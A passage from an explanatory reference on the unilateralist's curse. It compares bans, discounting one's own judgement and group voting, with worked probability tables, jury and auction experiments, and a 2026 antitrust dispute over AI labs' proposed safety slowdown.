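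### Who draws the boundary

Somebody has to decide which steps belong to the forbidden class, and they may get it wrong. If they define the class by its danger ("no risky research"), each person has to judge whether their own project is dangerous, which is the judgement the ban was supposed to replace. On Karnofsky's view of AI work, such a class might also cover nearly the whole field.

A boundary based on a visible feature avoids these difficulties. The law already defines unlawful violence, and anyone can see whether a company has made a model available for download. But visible features don't always match how dangerous a step is, so the ruled-out class will include some harmless steps and leave out some harmful ones. A misplaced boundary also leads everyone to make the same mistake in every case it misclassifies, whereas people who judge case by case make different mistakes.

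The curse can also affect decisions about which classes of strategy to rule out. Suppose any one of eleven respected people can rule out a class by warning against it, and each independently judges correctly nine times in ten. There is then a 69% chance that they will rule out a class that should stay open. They can avoid this if they decide by majority vote. But a group that can hold a trustworthy vote on a class can often hold one on a particular case, so it may not need the ban unless the details of the case must stay secret.

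People can also use a class to decide which cases need more scrutiny. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for papers that were especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped lift the curse. If the editors put a harmless paper in the wrong class, they lost some time but could still publish it.

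### Who keeps to the ban

A ban restrains only the people who follow it, who are likely to be the most conscientious. Yudkowsky writes that the leaders of the movement against building superhuman AI were begging their supporters not to be violent, but somebody still threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that leaders should try to restrain their followers but can't be expected to succeed every time.

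The effect of partial compliance depends on who ignores the ban. In this reference's calculation, eight of the eleven judges abstain and the other three follow the naive rule. Each of the eight is right nine times in ten. The table shows the results when the other three are equally reliable and when each is right only six times in ten.

| Who acts on their own judgement | Chance that somebody takes a harmful step | Chance that somebody takes a good step |
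|---|---|---|
| All eleven, all 90% reliable | 69% | almost 100% |
| Only three, 90% reliable | 27% | 99.9% |
| All eleven, three of them 60% reliable | 91% | almost 100% |
| Only three, 60% reliable | 78% | 94% |

If the three who ignore the ban are as reliable as everyone else, partial compliance cuts the risk of harm by more than half, and the group still takes nearly every good step. If they are the least reliable members, the eight who comply give up their freedom to act but reduce the risk only from 91% to 78%. The second case may be closer to reality, since Saad expects less reliable and less risk-averse actors to act alone most often.

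A careful person has more reason to abstain when careless people will act anyway, because acting then helps only if all the others have overlooked a good step. Suppose that half of all proposals are good and that three judges with 60% reliability are ignoring the ban. If one of the careful judges joins them, the chance that somebody takes a good step rises by about 6 percentage points, and the chance that somebody takes a bad one rises by about 2. The careful judge should therefore abstain if a bad step does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. If nobody else were going to act, the harm would have to be more than nine times as great.

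That calculation assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. In a race to build advanced AI, a careful company may do less harm by winning than a careless one would, so the outcome could be worse if the careful company abstains. Saunders takes this possibility seriously, but thinks a company should weigh how much worse a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing, and should seriously try alternatives such as negotiation before racing.

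A ban also gives people who reject it little reason to change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project, and one of them is determined to go ahead whatever the others decide. If the other four plan to vote on the project, they can exclude the fifth from the vote until it agrees to respect the result, which gives it some reason to cooperate. They can't offer this incentive if they have already renounced the project, because there is no vote for the fifth to join.

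## Discounting one's own judgement instead of abstaining

People who take the unilateralist's curse seriously but find a ban too blunt can instead discount their own judgement and require a stronger case before acting alone. Unlike people who abstain entirely, they will still act when the case looks strong enough.

Discounting needs no meeting, vote or committee, so it suits people who can't identify each other or can't discuss a step without revealing dangerous details. But each person has to decide alone how strong the case for acting must be, and then keep to that standard when their own plan doesn't meet it.

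### The decisive case

One reason to distrust your judgement is that other sensible people disagree with you. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people must agree if they start from the same beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Nobody in such a group could be more optimistic than the rest. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it is doubtful that real people start from the same beliefs, and people who can't talk freely have trouble making their conclusions common knowledge.

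Bostrom and colleagues also describe a method from auction theory that works without communication. A rational bidder for an oil tract works out what the tract would be worth if every other company's experts had guessed lower than its own, because that will be the case if it wins. It then lowers its bid accordingly, below its own experts' estimate. Economists call this bid shading.

Someone thinking of acting alone can reason in the same way. Their choice matters only if nobody else acts, so they should ask how good the step would be, assuming everyone else who could take it has held back.

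The simplest example has two people. As in the earlier worked case, true values vary around zero with a variance of 1, and errors have the same variance. Suppose you both use a bar of 0.54, and you estimate a step's value at exactly that. In this model half of any estimate is, on average, error, so your best guess at the true value is 0.27. But the other person hasn't acted, so their estimate was below 0.54, and allowing for that lowers your best guess to zero. You would gain nothing on average by acting on an estimate of exactly 0.54, but you would gain on average by acting on a higher one, so 0.54 is the best bar for two people. With four people, you have to allow for three others who held back, and the best bar is 1.

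By this reference's calculation, the best bar for five people is about 1.1. Compared with the naive rule, it cuts the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 58% to 8%, and the chance that somebody takes a step worth +1 only from 99.99% to 95%. The average gain per proposal rises from 0.21 to 0.33. A majority vote would gain 0.35, so in this model five people can do almost as well without communicating as they would by voting.

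The same reasoning can support waiting instead of giving up. In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, Saad applies it to steps whose timing matters, such as starting a movement for AI rights. If you would start the movement long before anyone else, that is evidence that you would be starting it too early. The evidence weakens as you approach the time when others would act. An advocate who reasons this way might postpone a campaign by some years, whereas a ban would rule it out at any time.

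### Why "never act" does not follow

Taken one step further, decisive-case reasoning seems to imply that nobody should ever act alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* explains why it doesn't.

In the essay's example, a group of scientists must each decide whether to write a paper about a dangerous virus. One paper is enough to make the information public. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Each scientist has a favourable or unfavourable impression of publication. They are all equally likely to be right, and their errors are independent. They all want the best outcome, and none of them knows what the others think.

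Suppose fifteen scientists, each right 75% of the time, all follow the naive rule. You are one of them, and your impression is favourable. Your choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which under the naive rule means that their impressions are all unfavourable. You are no more reliable than they are, so one of their impressions cancels out yours and the other thirteen count against publication. The odds that publication would be good are then about one in 1.6 million, so you should stay silent.

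So the naive rule is not an equilibrium, except in very small groups, because someone could improve the expected outcome by changing only their own rule. With two equally reliable people, one favourable and one unfavourable impression leave the odds even, so neither has a reason to abandon the naive rule.

It doesn't follow that everyone should stay silent whatever their impression, because if the other fourteen did so, you could learn nothing from their silence. Your own impression, which is right 75% of the time, would then be a reason to write the paper. But if everyone acted on their own impression, the original argument for staying silent would apply again.

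The essay resolves the circle with a result from voting theory. In the equilibrium it describes, people with an unfavourable impression never act, and people with a favourable one act some of the time, at random. Let n be the number of people, p the probability that an impression is right, and s the probability that a person with a favourable impression acts. A given person acts with probability ps if the step is good and (1 − p)s if it is harmful. Someone with a favourable impression will be willing to leave the decision to chance only if acting and holding back look equally good to them in the decisive case. That requires:

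p(1 − ps)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)s)ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is proportional to the probability that the step is good, your impression is favourable and nobody else acts. The right side is the corresponding quantity for a harmful step. The higher s is, the more strongly other people's inaction counts as evidence against the step, so you would rather hold back when s is high and act when it is low. For fifteen people who are right 75% of the time, the two sides are equal when s is about 14.5%. The table compares the results with those of four other ways of deciding.

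| Who decides | Takes a harmful step | Misses a good step | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen follow the naive rule | 98.7% | almost 0% | 49% |
| All fifteen act on 14.5% of favourable impressions | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30% |
| One of the fifteen, picked arbitrarily | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Nobody ever acts | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Discounting lowers the chance that somebody takes a harmful step and keeps it from rising as the group grows. Under the naive rule, that chance is 76% with five people, 99% with fifteen and practically 100% in a very large group. In the mixed equilibrium, it stays between 42% and 43% in all three cases, because each person acts less often when more people could act.

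But a 43% chance of taking a harmful step is still high, and fifteen people who each reason perfectly do slightly worse than one of them deciding for everybody. In this example the group acts on about 62% of proposals, although only half are good. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* suggests that Bostrom and colleagues may have gone too far in saying that sufficiently rational people lift the curse.

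The fifteen scientists do worse than the five people with a numerical bar because their impressions are only yes or no. People with numerical estimates can act on the strong ones and ignore the rest, but the scientists have no strong cases to pick out and can only act less often. Discounting therefore works best when somebody might have much better evidence than usual and would recognize that they did.

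For people with coarse impressions, discounting quickly loses its advantage over a ban as the harm of a mistake grows relative to the good of a success. In the example with equal stakes, the fifteen gain about 0.20 per proposal by acting on 14.5% of their favourable impressions. If a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, their best policy is to act on about 5.6% of them, but they then miss more than half of the good steps and gain only 0.05 per proposal. If a mistake does three times as much harm, a person who is right 75% of the time should never act alone, so discounting and abstention become the same policy.

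Nobody would solve the equation above before deciding whether to publish a paper. A commenter on the essay asked whether the result simplifies to a rule of thumb in which each person acts with a probability chosen so that, if everyone shared their view of the step, the chance of somebody acting would equal their confidence in it. This rule comes close to the equation but isn't equivalent. If fifteen people who are each 75% confident follow it, they act on about 9% of favourable impressions, and the group is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 30% using the equation. A rough discount therefore gives most of the benefit, at least for people who know how many others could act.

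### What other people's inaction is worth as evidence

In the models so far, everyone has considered the step. In practice, some people may not have acted because they never thought of it or lacked the time or money. Saad recommends asking how likely it is that others have already had the idea and, if they have, why none seems to have acted on it.

The decision can depend on how likely other people are to have considered the step. Suppose again that there are fourteen others, each right 75% of the time, who will follow the naive rule if they consider the step. If each has an even chance of having considered it, their inaction outweighs your favourable impression, and the probability that the step is good is only about 3%. If each has a one-in-ten chance, the probability is 59%, and you should act if the stakes are equal. The decision changes when that chance is 14.5%, the same figure as before,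 because you can't distinguish a person who never thought of the step from one who thought of it and decided at random to hold back. A new idea that few people are in a position to have therefore needs a much smaller discount than an obvious one.

Shared errors also weaken the evidence that other people's refusals provide. If fourteen people refuse because of the same forecast, someone who counts their refusals as fourteen separate judgements will discount their own judgement too heavily and miss good steps. However, the forecast may still be too optimistic, and thinking about the case in which one's own choice decides the outcome will not correct that.

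People can also make fewer errors. In Saad's example of ten organisations, each wrong 10% of the time, he supposes that searching their own plans for flaws would reduce the error rate to 7%. The chance that none of them takes a harmful step would then rise from 35% to 48%. Unlike a higher bar for acting, better checking reduces harmful steps without giving up good ones.

Saad thinks decisive-case reasoning may need adjusting in some cases where several people's actions make a difference jointly but not individually, and where your choice is also evidence of what the others will choose. The scientists' circular argument depends on the related fact that you can't interpret the others' silence until you know what rule they follow.

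It also matters whether the others discount their own judgement. If fourteen of the fifteen scientists follow the naive rule, at least one of them will publish a harmful finding 98.2% of the time. As the essay says, a careful person can correct their own mistake alone, but if the fifteenth scientist does so by discounting, the chance that somebody publishes falls by only half a percentage point.

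### Jurors who vote against their own evidence

The essay takes its equilibrium from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any juror can cause an acquittal alone, so acquitting corresponds to taking the step and convicting to nobody taking it. A juror who has seen evidence of innocence affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If the others are voting honestly, they have all seen evidence of guilt, which gives the juror reason to vote to convict too.

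Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that when jurors reason strategically under a unanimity rule, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty can both be common, and larger juries may convict innocent people more often. Many people instead expect the rule to protect the innocent while letting more guilty people go. The fifteen scientists face a version of the same problem, because the chance of missing a good step rises with the size of the group, from about 14% in a group of five to 18% in a group of fifteen and 19% in a very large group.

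In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. They put subjects in groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity for the equivalent of a conviction, and let some groups deliberate first. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence. Game theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well.

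This is encouraging for discounting, since many ordinary subjects gave up a view they had evidence for when one vote could decide the matter. But the groups were small, and someone had explained the voting rule to the subjects. A person acting alone in real life may not realise that others face the same choice.

The advice to second-guess yourself applies only to people who can't communicate with each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) changes the jury model by letting jurors communicate or by allowing mistrials. With either change, there are general conditions under which it is an equilibrium for jurors to vote as their own evidence suggests, and unanimous verdicts then produce fewer errors than any other voting rule. So people who can consult each other should report what they really think, because if they discount their views first, the others lose information they need.

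### Whether people raise the bar enough

The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Lewis and colleagues. Besides the eight main experiments, their working paper reports three supplemental ones with 847 participants. In the main experiments, members of the public played games for money, while the professionals, including the AI researchers, responded to scenarios. The evidence about AI researchers is therefore about what they say they would do in a hypothetical case.

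*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, reconstructs the rules of the game in the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member imposes B. Each member privately receives a clue pointing to one of the boxes and is told the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the clue is right. Each member has a minimum reliability for acting, and imposes B if their clue points to B and is at least that reliable.

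Under these rules, the best bar rises steeply with the size of the group, from about 74% for three people to 84% for six and 97% for fifty. The bars people actually used hardly changed with group size. In the formula that Baldava fitted to the experimental results, the average bar is about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of fifty. The table shows what would happen if every member used the average bar.

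| Group size | People's average bar | Best bar | Wrongly opens B, at people's bar | Wrongly opens B, at best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% | 16% | 19% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% | 93% | 6% |

*The last two columns give the chance that the group opens B when the prize is in A.*

People's average bar was about right for a group of three, but they used almost the same bar in a group of fifty, where it was far too low. The real results for large groups would be even worse than the table suggests, because people's bars varied widely and one person with a low bar is enough to open the wrong box.

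The same pattern helps to reconcile Lewis and colleagues' results with Guarnaschelli and colleagues' jury experiment, which found strategic behaviour in groups of three and six. Lewis and colleagues' players also did well in groups of three. Neither result suggests that people understand how much more careful they need to be when dozens of others could act. The experiments differ in other ways, so group size may be only part of the explanation.

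People were also more cautious when the prize was larger. In Baldava's formula, raising it from one cent to one dollar raises the average bar by about four percentage points. A perfectly rational player wouldn't change their bar, because the prize is worth the same in either box and only the probabilities matter. The extra caution fits Lewis and colleagues' finding that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad result. With the one-dollar prize, the average bar is about 80% in a group of three, which is slightly too high, and about 81% in a group of fifty, which is still much too low. Fear of responsibility can therefore offset the curse in a small group, but it doesn't increase nearly enough with group size to offset it in a large one.

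Discounting is also easier in the game than it would be in real life, because players knew exactly how reliable each clue was. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding has to judge the reliability of their own opinion. An overconfident person could require 97% confidence before publishing, and then feel that confident when only 77% was justified.

### Evidence from auctions

Experienced companies may be better than experimental subjects at discounting their own judgement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), which found that firms' bidding was impressively rational. If the firms learned to do this from their own losses, the result is weak evidence about people who take one-off steps for the common good.

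Laboratory evidence also shows what kind of mistake people make. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the average bids from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers made offers to a seller. A buyer should consider which sellers would accept a given offer, since a seller with something valuable will turn down a low one. A buyer who ignores this will offer too much in one version of the experiment and too little in another, where they overlook that a higher offer would also attract sellers with better goods.

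Buyers made both errors. In the first version they offered an average of 3.78, when a rational buyer would have offered about 3.00. In the second they offered 0.74 instead of about 1.00. In a third version, where ignoring the seller's reasons makes no difference, they offered 2.03 and the rational offer was 2.00. The model in which buyers completely ignore those reasons predicted offers of 3.56 and 0.81 in the first two versions, much closer to the actual offers than the rational ones were.

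This suggests that people err because they fail to ask what other people's choices reveal, not simply because they are too eager to act. When anyone can act alone, this mistake leads people to act too often, and a ban would counteract it. When anyone can veto a plan, the same mistake leads them to block too many good plans, and a general habit of saying no would make that worse. Teaching people to consider the case in which their own choice is decisive would help in both situations.

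### From too little caution to none

Forbidding people to act would do slightly worse than leaving them alone, even in a large group that discounts far too little, as long as the two possible mistakes are equally bad. In the two-box game, a group that never opens B finds the prize 50% of the time. By this reference's calculation, fifty people using their usual bar of 77% would find it about 53% of the time, and fifty people using the best bar would find it about 96% of the time.

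That advantage disappears if wrongly opening B loses even 10% more than correctly opening it gains, and the fifty would then do better with a ban. If it loses ten times as much and they keep to their usual bar, they will lose more than 4 per round on average, while a ban would lose nothing. With the best bar for that case, about 98%, they would gain 0.34 per round. People might raise their bars if they knew that one mistake was so much worse than the other, but they would have to raise them by about twenty percentage points, and the experiment gives no evidence that they would do so unprompted.

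Three people using their usual bar of 76%, by contrast, do better than a ban unless the harm from wrongly opening B reaches about five times the gain from correctly opening it. A rule that forbade three well-informed organisations from acting could therefore do more harm than good, even though the same rule would protect a crowd of fifty.

The evidence gives good reason to distrust people who say they have allowed for the curse, especially when many others could have taken the same step. It doesn't show that people should never act, because it measures how far they fall short of the best threshold for acting, and in this game people using that threshold would still sometimes act. For people acting alone, abstaining becomes the best policy when nobody could have evidence strong enough to justify the risk, as with the fifteen scientists once a mistake does three times as much harm as a success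 does good. Anyone defending a ban on these grounds has to argue that the judgements in question are too coarse to provide such evidence, which is a claim about the information available to the people deciding, not about their psychology.

A group can also reduce the damage without asking anyone to discount their own judgement more. Baldava notes that Lewis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of people who can act. If only three of the fifty players could open box B, and those three kept their usual threshold for acting, the chance of wrongly opening it would fall from 93% to 16%. If the prize was in B, the group would still open it about 81% of the time.

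## Deciding as a group instead of abstaining

Someone who discounts their own judgement still decides alone, knowing only that nobody else has acted. A group that decides together can learn what its members think and why. As under a ban, members give up the power to act alone, but the group can still take a step that most of them believe would help.

### Five procedures

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways for a group to decide together. Members can pool their evidence and reasoning and act on the best joint estimate, but this takes time, and people who have heard all the same facts may still disagree. Alternatively, everyone able to take the step can vote and promise to accept the majority's decision. A majority approves only if the median estimate of the step's value is above zero, so one overly optimistic member can't make the group act. Voting also reduces bias if the members'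 biases are at least partly independent.

Where laws or customs settle who decides, members can defer to them. This is easier than inventing a procedure because many people already accept those rules, but the person they designate may be biased. If members can't meet, they can let one arbitrarily chosen person decide, for example by a rule that only the tallest may act. Alternatively, each can imagine how a vote would go and act only if they expect a majority in favour.

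Bostrom and colleagues compare the payoffs for a group of five. The figures below follow from their assumptions, and the values of steps vary around zero as before.

| How the five decide | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of taking a step worth +1 | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who approves acts (naive rule) | 58% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
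| Each acts alone, using the best bar | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| They pool their estimates | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |
| They know the true value | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Nobody ever acts | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Letting the tallest member decide achieves about 70% of the possible gain without communication. A vote achieves almost 90%, and pooling adds little more. In this model, though, each person's estimate is equally informative. In a real group, one member may know a decisive fact that the others lack, and the others would outvote them if the group voted without discussion.

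The table has no row for deferring to an institution because the result depends on the institution. An official who decides alone will do about as well as the tallest member would, and a committee may do as well as a vote.

How well an imagined vote works depends on how well members can predict each other's views. If everyone predicts perfectly, it gives the same result as a real vote. But if a member knows only their own estimate, imagining a vote doesn't help. Since steps are worth zero on average, a positive estimate makes it more likely than not that most of the others have positive estimates too. The member will therefore expect to win the vote whenever they favour the step, and so will act just as they would under the naive rule. Imagining a vote helps only if members know something more about their colleagues, for example that they rejected a similar plan last year.

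Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to combine these methods. People would defer to an institution where a suitable one exists, vote where they can communicate, and imagine a vote where they can't.

Consultation can help even if nobody gives up the right to act. In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, Saad supposes that each of ten organisations would cut its error rate from 10% to 3% if outsiders as well as its own staff checked its plans for flaws. The chance that none of them takes a harmful step would then rise from 35% to about 74%. If they took a vote and required six approvals, that chance would be above 99.9%.

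### "Comply in action, defy in thought"

This slogan describes what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference. A member who loses a vote accepts the result but doesn't have to believe the majority was right, and can keep arguing against it. Discounting differs because it requires people to revise their own estimates before they decide.

Members who keep their own opinions also make the vote more accurate. If the eleven judges from the earlier example all adopt the view of whoever speaks first, the group is wrong 10% of the time instead of 0.03%. So members should hold firmly to their own views while the group is discussing a step, then cooperate once it has decided. A minority that keeps making its case also gives the group a reason to reconsider when new evidence arrives.

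Under a norm of deciding as a group, members who are right but overruled have to stand by while the group does something harmful or fails to do something valuable. Bostrom and colleagues think that not only rule consequentialists could accept this, because people with other moral theories could see the norm as a practical aid to serving the common good.

### How many members must agree

A group that votes still has to choose how many approvals it needs. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) compares the two extremes. Under unanimity every member must approve, and under polyarchy one approval is enough, as in the unilateralist's curse. If two people each have a 50% chance of approving a project, the group approves it 25% of the time under unanimity and 75% of the time under polyarchy.

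They then ask what preferences would make a single person behave as the group does. They convert each member's preferences into a probability of approving a project, combine the probabilities using the group's rule, and work back to the preferences that would produce the combined probability. Under unanimity, these preferences roughly match those of whichever member likes the project least, and under polyarchy, those of whichever member likes it most.

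In Csaszar and Eklund's main example, two managers consider a bet that either wins or loses 10. With the preferences assigned to them, the bolder manager would accept the bet alone if the chance of winning was at least 25%, and the more cautious one if it was at least 58%. Together they require 73% under unanimity and only 11% under polyarchy. The group is therefore more cautious than either manager under unanimity and bolder than either under polyarchy, and the effect grows as more people join. This is a stylised model of firms, and nobody has yet tested it on real groups.

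Replacing polyarchy with unanimity can therefore make a group miss good steps instead of taking bad ones. In the five-person model above, a group that requires unanimity almost never takes a step worth −1, but it takes a step worth +1 only 42% of the time. Its average gain is 0.21, the same as under the naive rule.

Larger possible harms call for more approvals, but not many more. Suppose half of all proposals are good and a bad step does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. The eleven judges then do best if they require seven approvals instead of six, gaining about 0.50 per proposal. If they require all eleven, they miss 69% of the good steps and gain only 0.16, which is still better than a ban, which gains nothing. These figures assume the judges' errors are independent.

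Requiring unanimity works even worse when members want different things. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction wants to hire theorists and the other empirical researchers. If both must agree, only candidates in the middle have much chance, and in their example even the most acceptable one gets approval only about 20% of the time. The curse assumes that people share a goal, so if a group can't agree on anything, its members may disagree about aims, and no voting rule will resolve that.

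### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' basic voting rule gives a vote to everyone who could take the step and nobody else. These people are often fairly easy to identify, but restricting the vote to them can bias the result. Suppose a hundred organisations consider developing a dangerous technology, and ninety correctly decide against it. The other ten develop it, so only they can use it. If only those ten vote, and none has changed its mind, they will approve its use unanimously. Bostrom and colleagues raise this worry in general terms, but it seems especially relevant to advanced AI, since the companies able to build the most capable systems are the ones that chose to try.

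A group could instead give votes only to people competent to judge. Three experts who are each right nine times in ten will reach a wrong majority decision 2.8% of the time. If eight people who are each right only six times in ten join them with equal votes, that figure rises to 9%. But somebody has to decide who counts as competent, and experts who trained together may make the same mistakes.

The argument for including everyone affected is mainly moral. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take a step favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. A two-to-one vote hardly seems enough to justify going ahead. But nobody can organise a vote of everyone affected when a step affects the whole world, so the practical choice is between bodies that might represent them. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open.

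### Members who won't be bound

In the geoengineering example, Bostrom and colleagues also see fairness as a reason to exclude the fifth nation, which won't accept the result of the vote. The other four give up some of their freedom to decide, and the fifth would influence them without doing the same. The four can still listen to its arguments, which may be good, without counting its vote.

A vote is worth holding even if one organisation ignores it. If nine of Saad's ten organisations follow a majority vote and the tenth acts on its own judgement, the chance of a harmful step falls from 65% to about 10%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the tenth organisation's mistakes.

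Saad also suggests bargaining. The group can make its preferred plan more attractive to a dissenter, or the dissenter can give up one project in exchange for influence over another. In his example, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, but both would prefer slow technical work to running the two campaigns at once, so they can agree to do the technical work. However, rewarding people for holding back gives others a reason to threaten to act.

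### When the proposal is dangerous to describe

Even when a full vote would reveal too much, a group can often consult a few people, and the first few provide most of the benefit of consultation.

Suppose a scientist has made a discovery that would do harm if it got out. The scientist and all their colleagues judge such questions correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, and each colleague who hears about the discovery has a 3% chance of leaking it. A scientist who decides alone will release it 10% of the time. One who wants to publish, but first asks some colleagues and follows the majority, does much better:

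| Colleagues consulted | Chance that the discovery gets out |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Two | 2.4% |
| Four | 1.6% |
| Ten | 2.6% |

When ten colleagues vote, a leak is a bigger danger than a mistaken decision. A small standing panel would suit such cases, particularly if its members come from different fields and the group chooses them before anyone has a discovery to discuss.

### AI companies and antitrust law

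AI companies face a further obstacle: US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a call for the industry to slow down until safety research catches up. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei the same day.

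Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* adds that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". On that reading of the law, each company must decide alone whether to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what the principle of conformity recommends.

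The court has so far dealt with procedure. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to split off from the case and go to arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company separate from the case (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision leaves open whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

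The companies disagree about whether they need special permission to talk to each other about safety. Amodei's essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Some requests seem to have gone further. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senators had already tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

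Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new rivals. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objects to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules behind a waiver. This again raises the problem of who gets a vote, since the companies able to build the most advanced AI are not the only competent judges or the only ones affected.

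The companies can probably discuss much of what they might want to without breaking antitrust law. In 2014 the two US federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be illegal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes the comparison with AI, arguing that companies can share vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques at fairly low risk, but that joint decisions about the pace of development or the timing of releases come much closer to an illegal restraint of trade. A binding vote on whether to go ahead with a risky system would therefore carry the most legal risk of the procedures.

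The dispute continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, partly because of a Supreme Court ruling.

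One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026, but in August it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Such guidance also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, although a court may find it persuasive. Companies would be legally safer if the government made the decision and they followed it, which is what Bostrom and colleagues mean by deferring to an institution.

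### When there is no procedure to use

If people may act only with the group's approval, then nobody may act when the group has no procedure for deciding and can't build one before the chance to act has passed. The principle of conformity doesn't require this, since it also allows people to discount their own judgement and act alone on strong enough evidence. But people whose evidence is too coarse for that can do no better than abstain.

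If a group needs time to set up a procedure, whether it should wait depends on how much value would be lost in the delay. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and the eleven judges can either let one of them decide now or vote later. If good and bad steps matter equally, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the value of a good step by less than about a fifth. If a bad step does ten times as much harm, letting a single judge decide loses an average of 0.05 times the value of a good step per proposal, so the group should wait for the vote even if most of the benefit disappears during the delay.

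Abstention of this kind is temporary, like the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research. It also gives power to anyone who can delay the vote, because they can block a step without arguing against it. A group that agrees to wait should therefore set a date for its decision and settle in advance who will decide if the vote hasn't taken place by then.

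## The objection that the argument licenses too much conformity

Bans, group decisions and higher bars for acting all make people less likely to act on their own judgement. Critics think people are already too reluctant to do that, and that the argument gives them another excuse to do nothing.

### Ellsberg, Galileo and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues raise the historical version of this objection themselves. They concede that it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries opposed them.

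The main example is Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who in 1971 gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the American position was. Many other people had clearance to read the papers and could have leaked them. Presumably most of them thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have expected to lose and would have kept the papers secret.

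Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have favoured the leak. Outsiders didn't know what the papers contained, but in a footnote about a similar case in their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking how outsiders would vote if they knew the facts. This makes Ellsberg's decision acceptable, but it weakens the rule. Anyone who wants to act can probably think of some electorate that would agree with them, and they have to guess how millions of strangers would judge facts those strangers have never seen.

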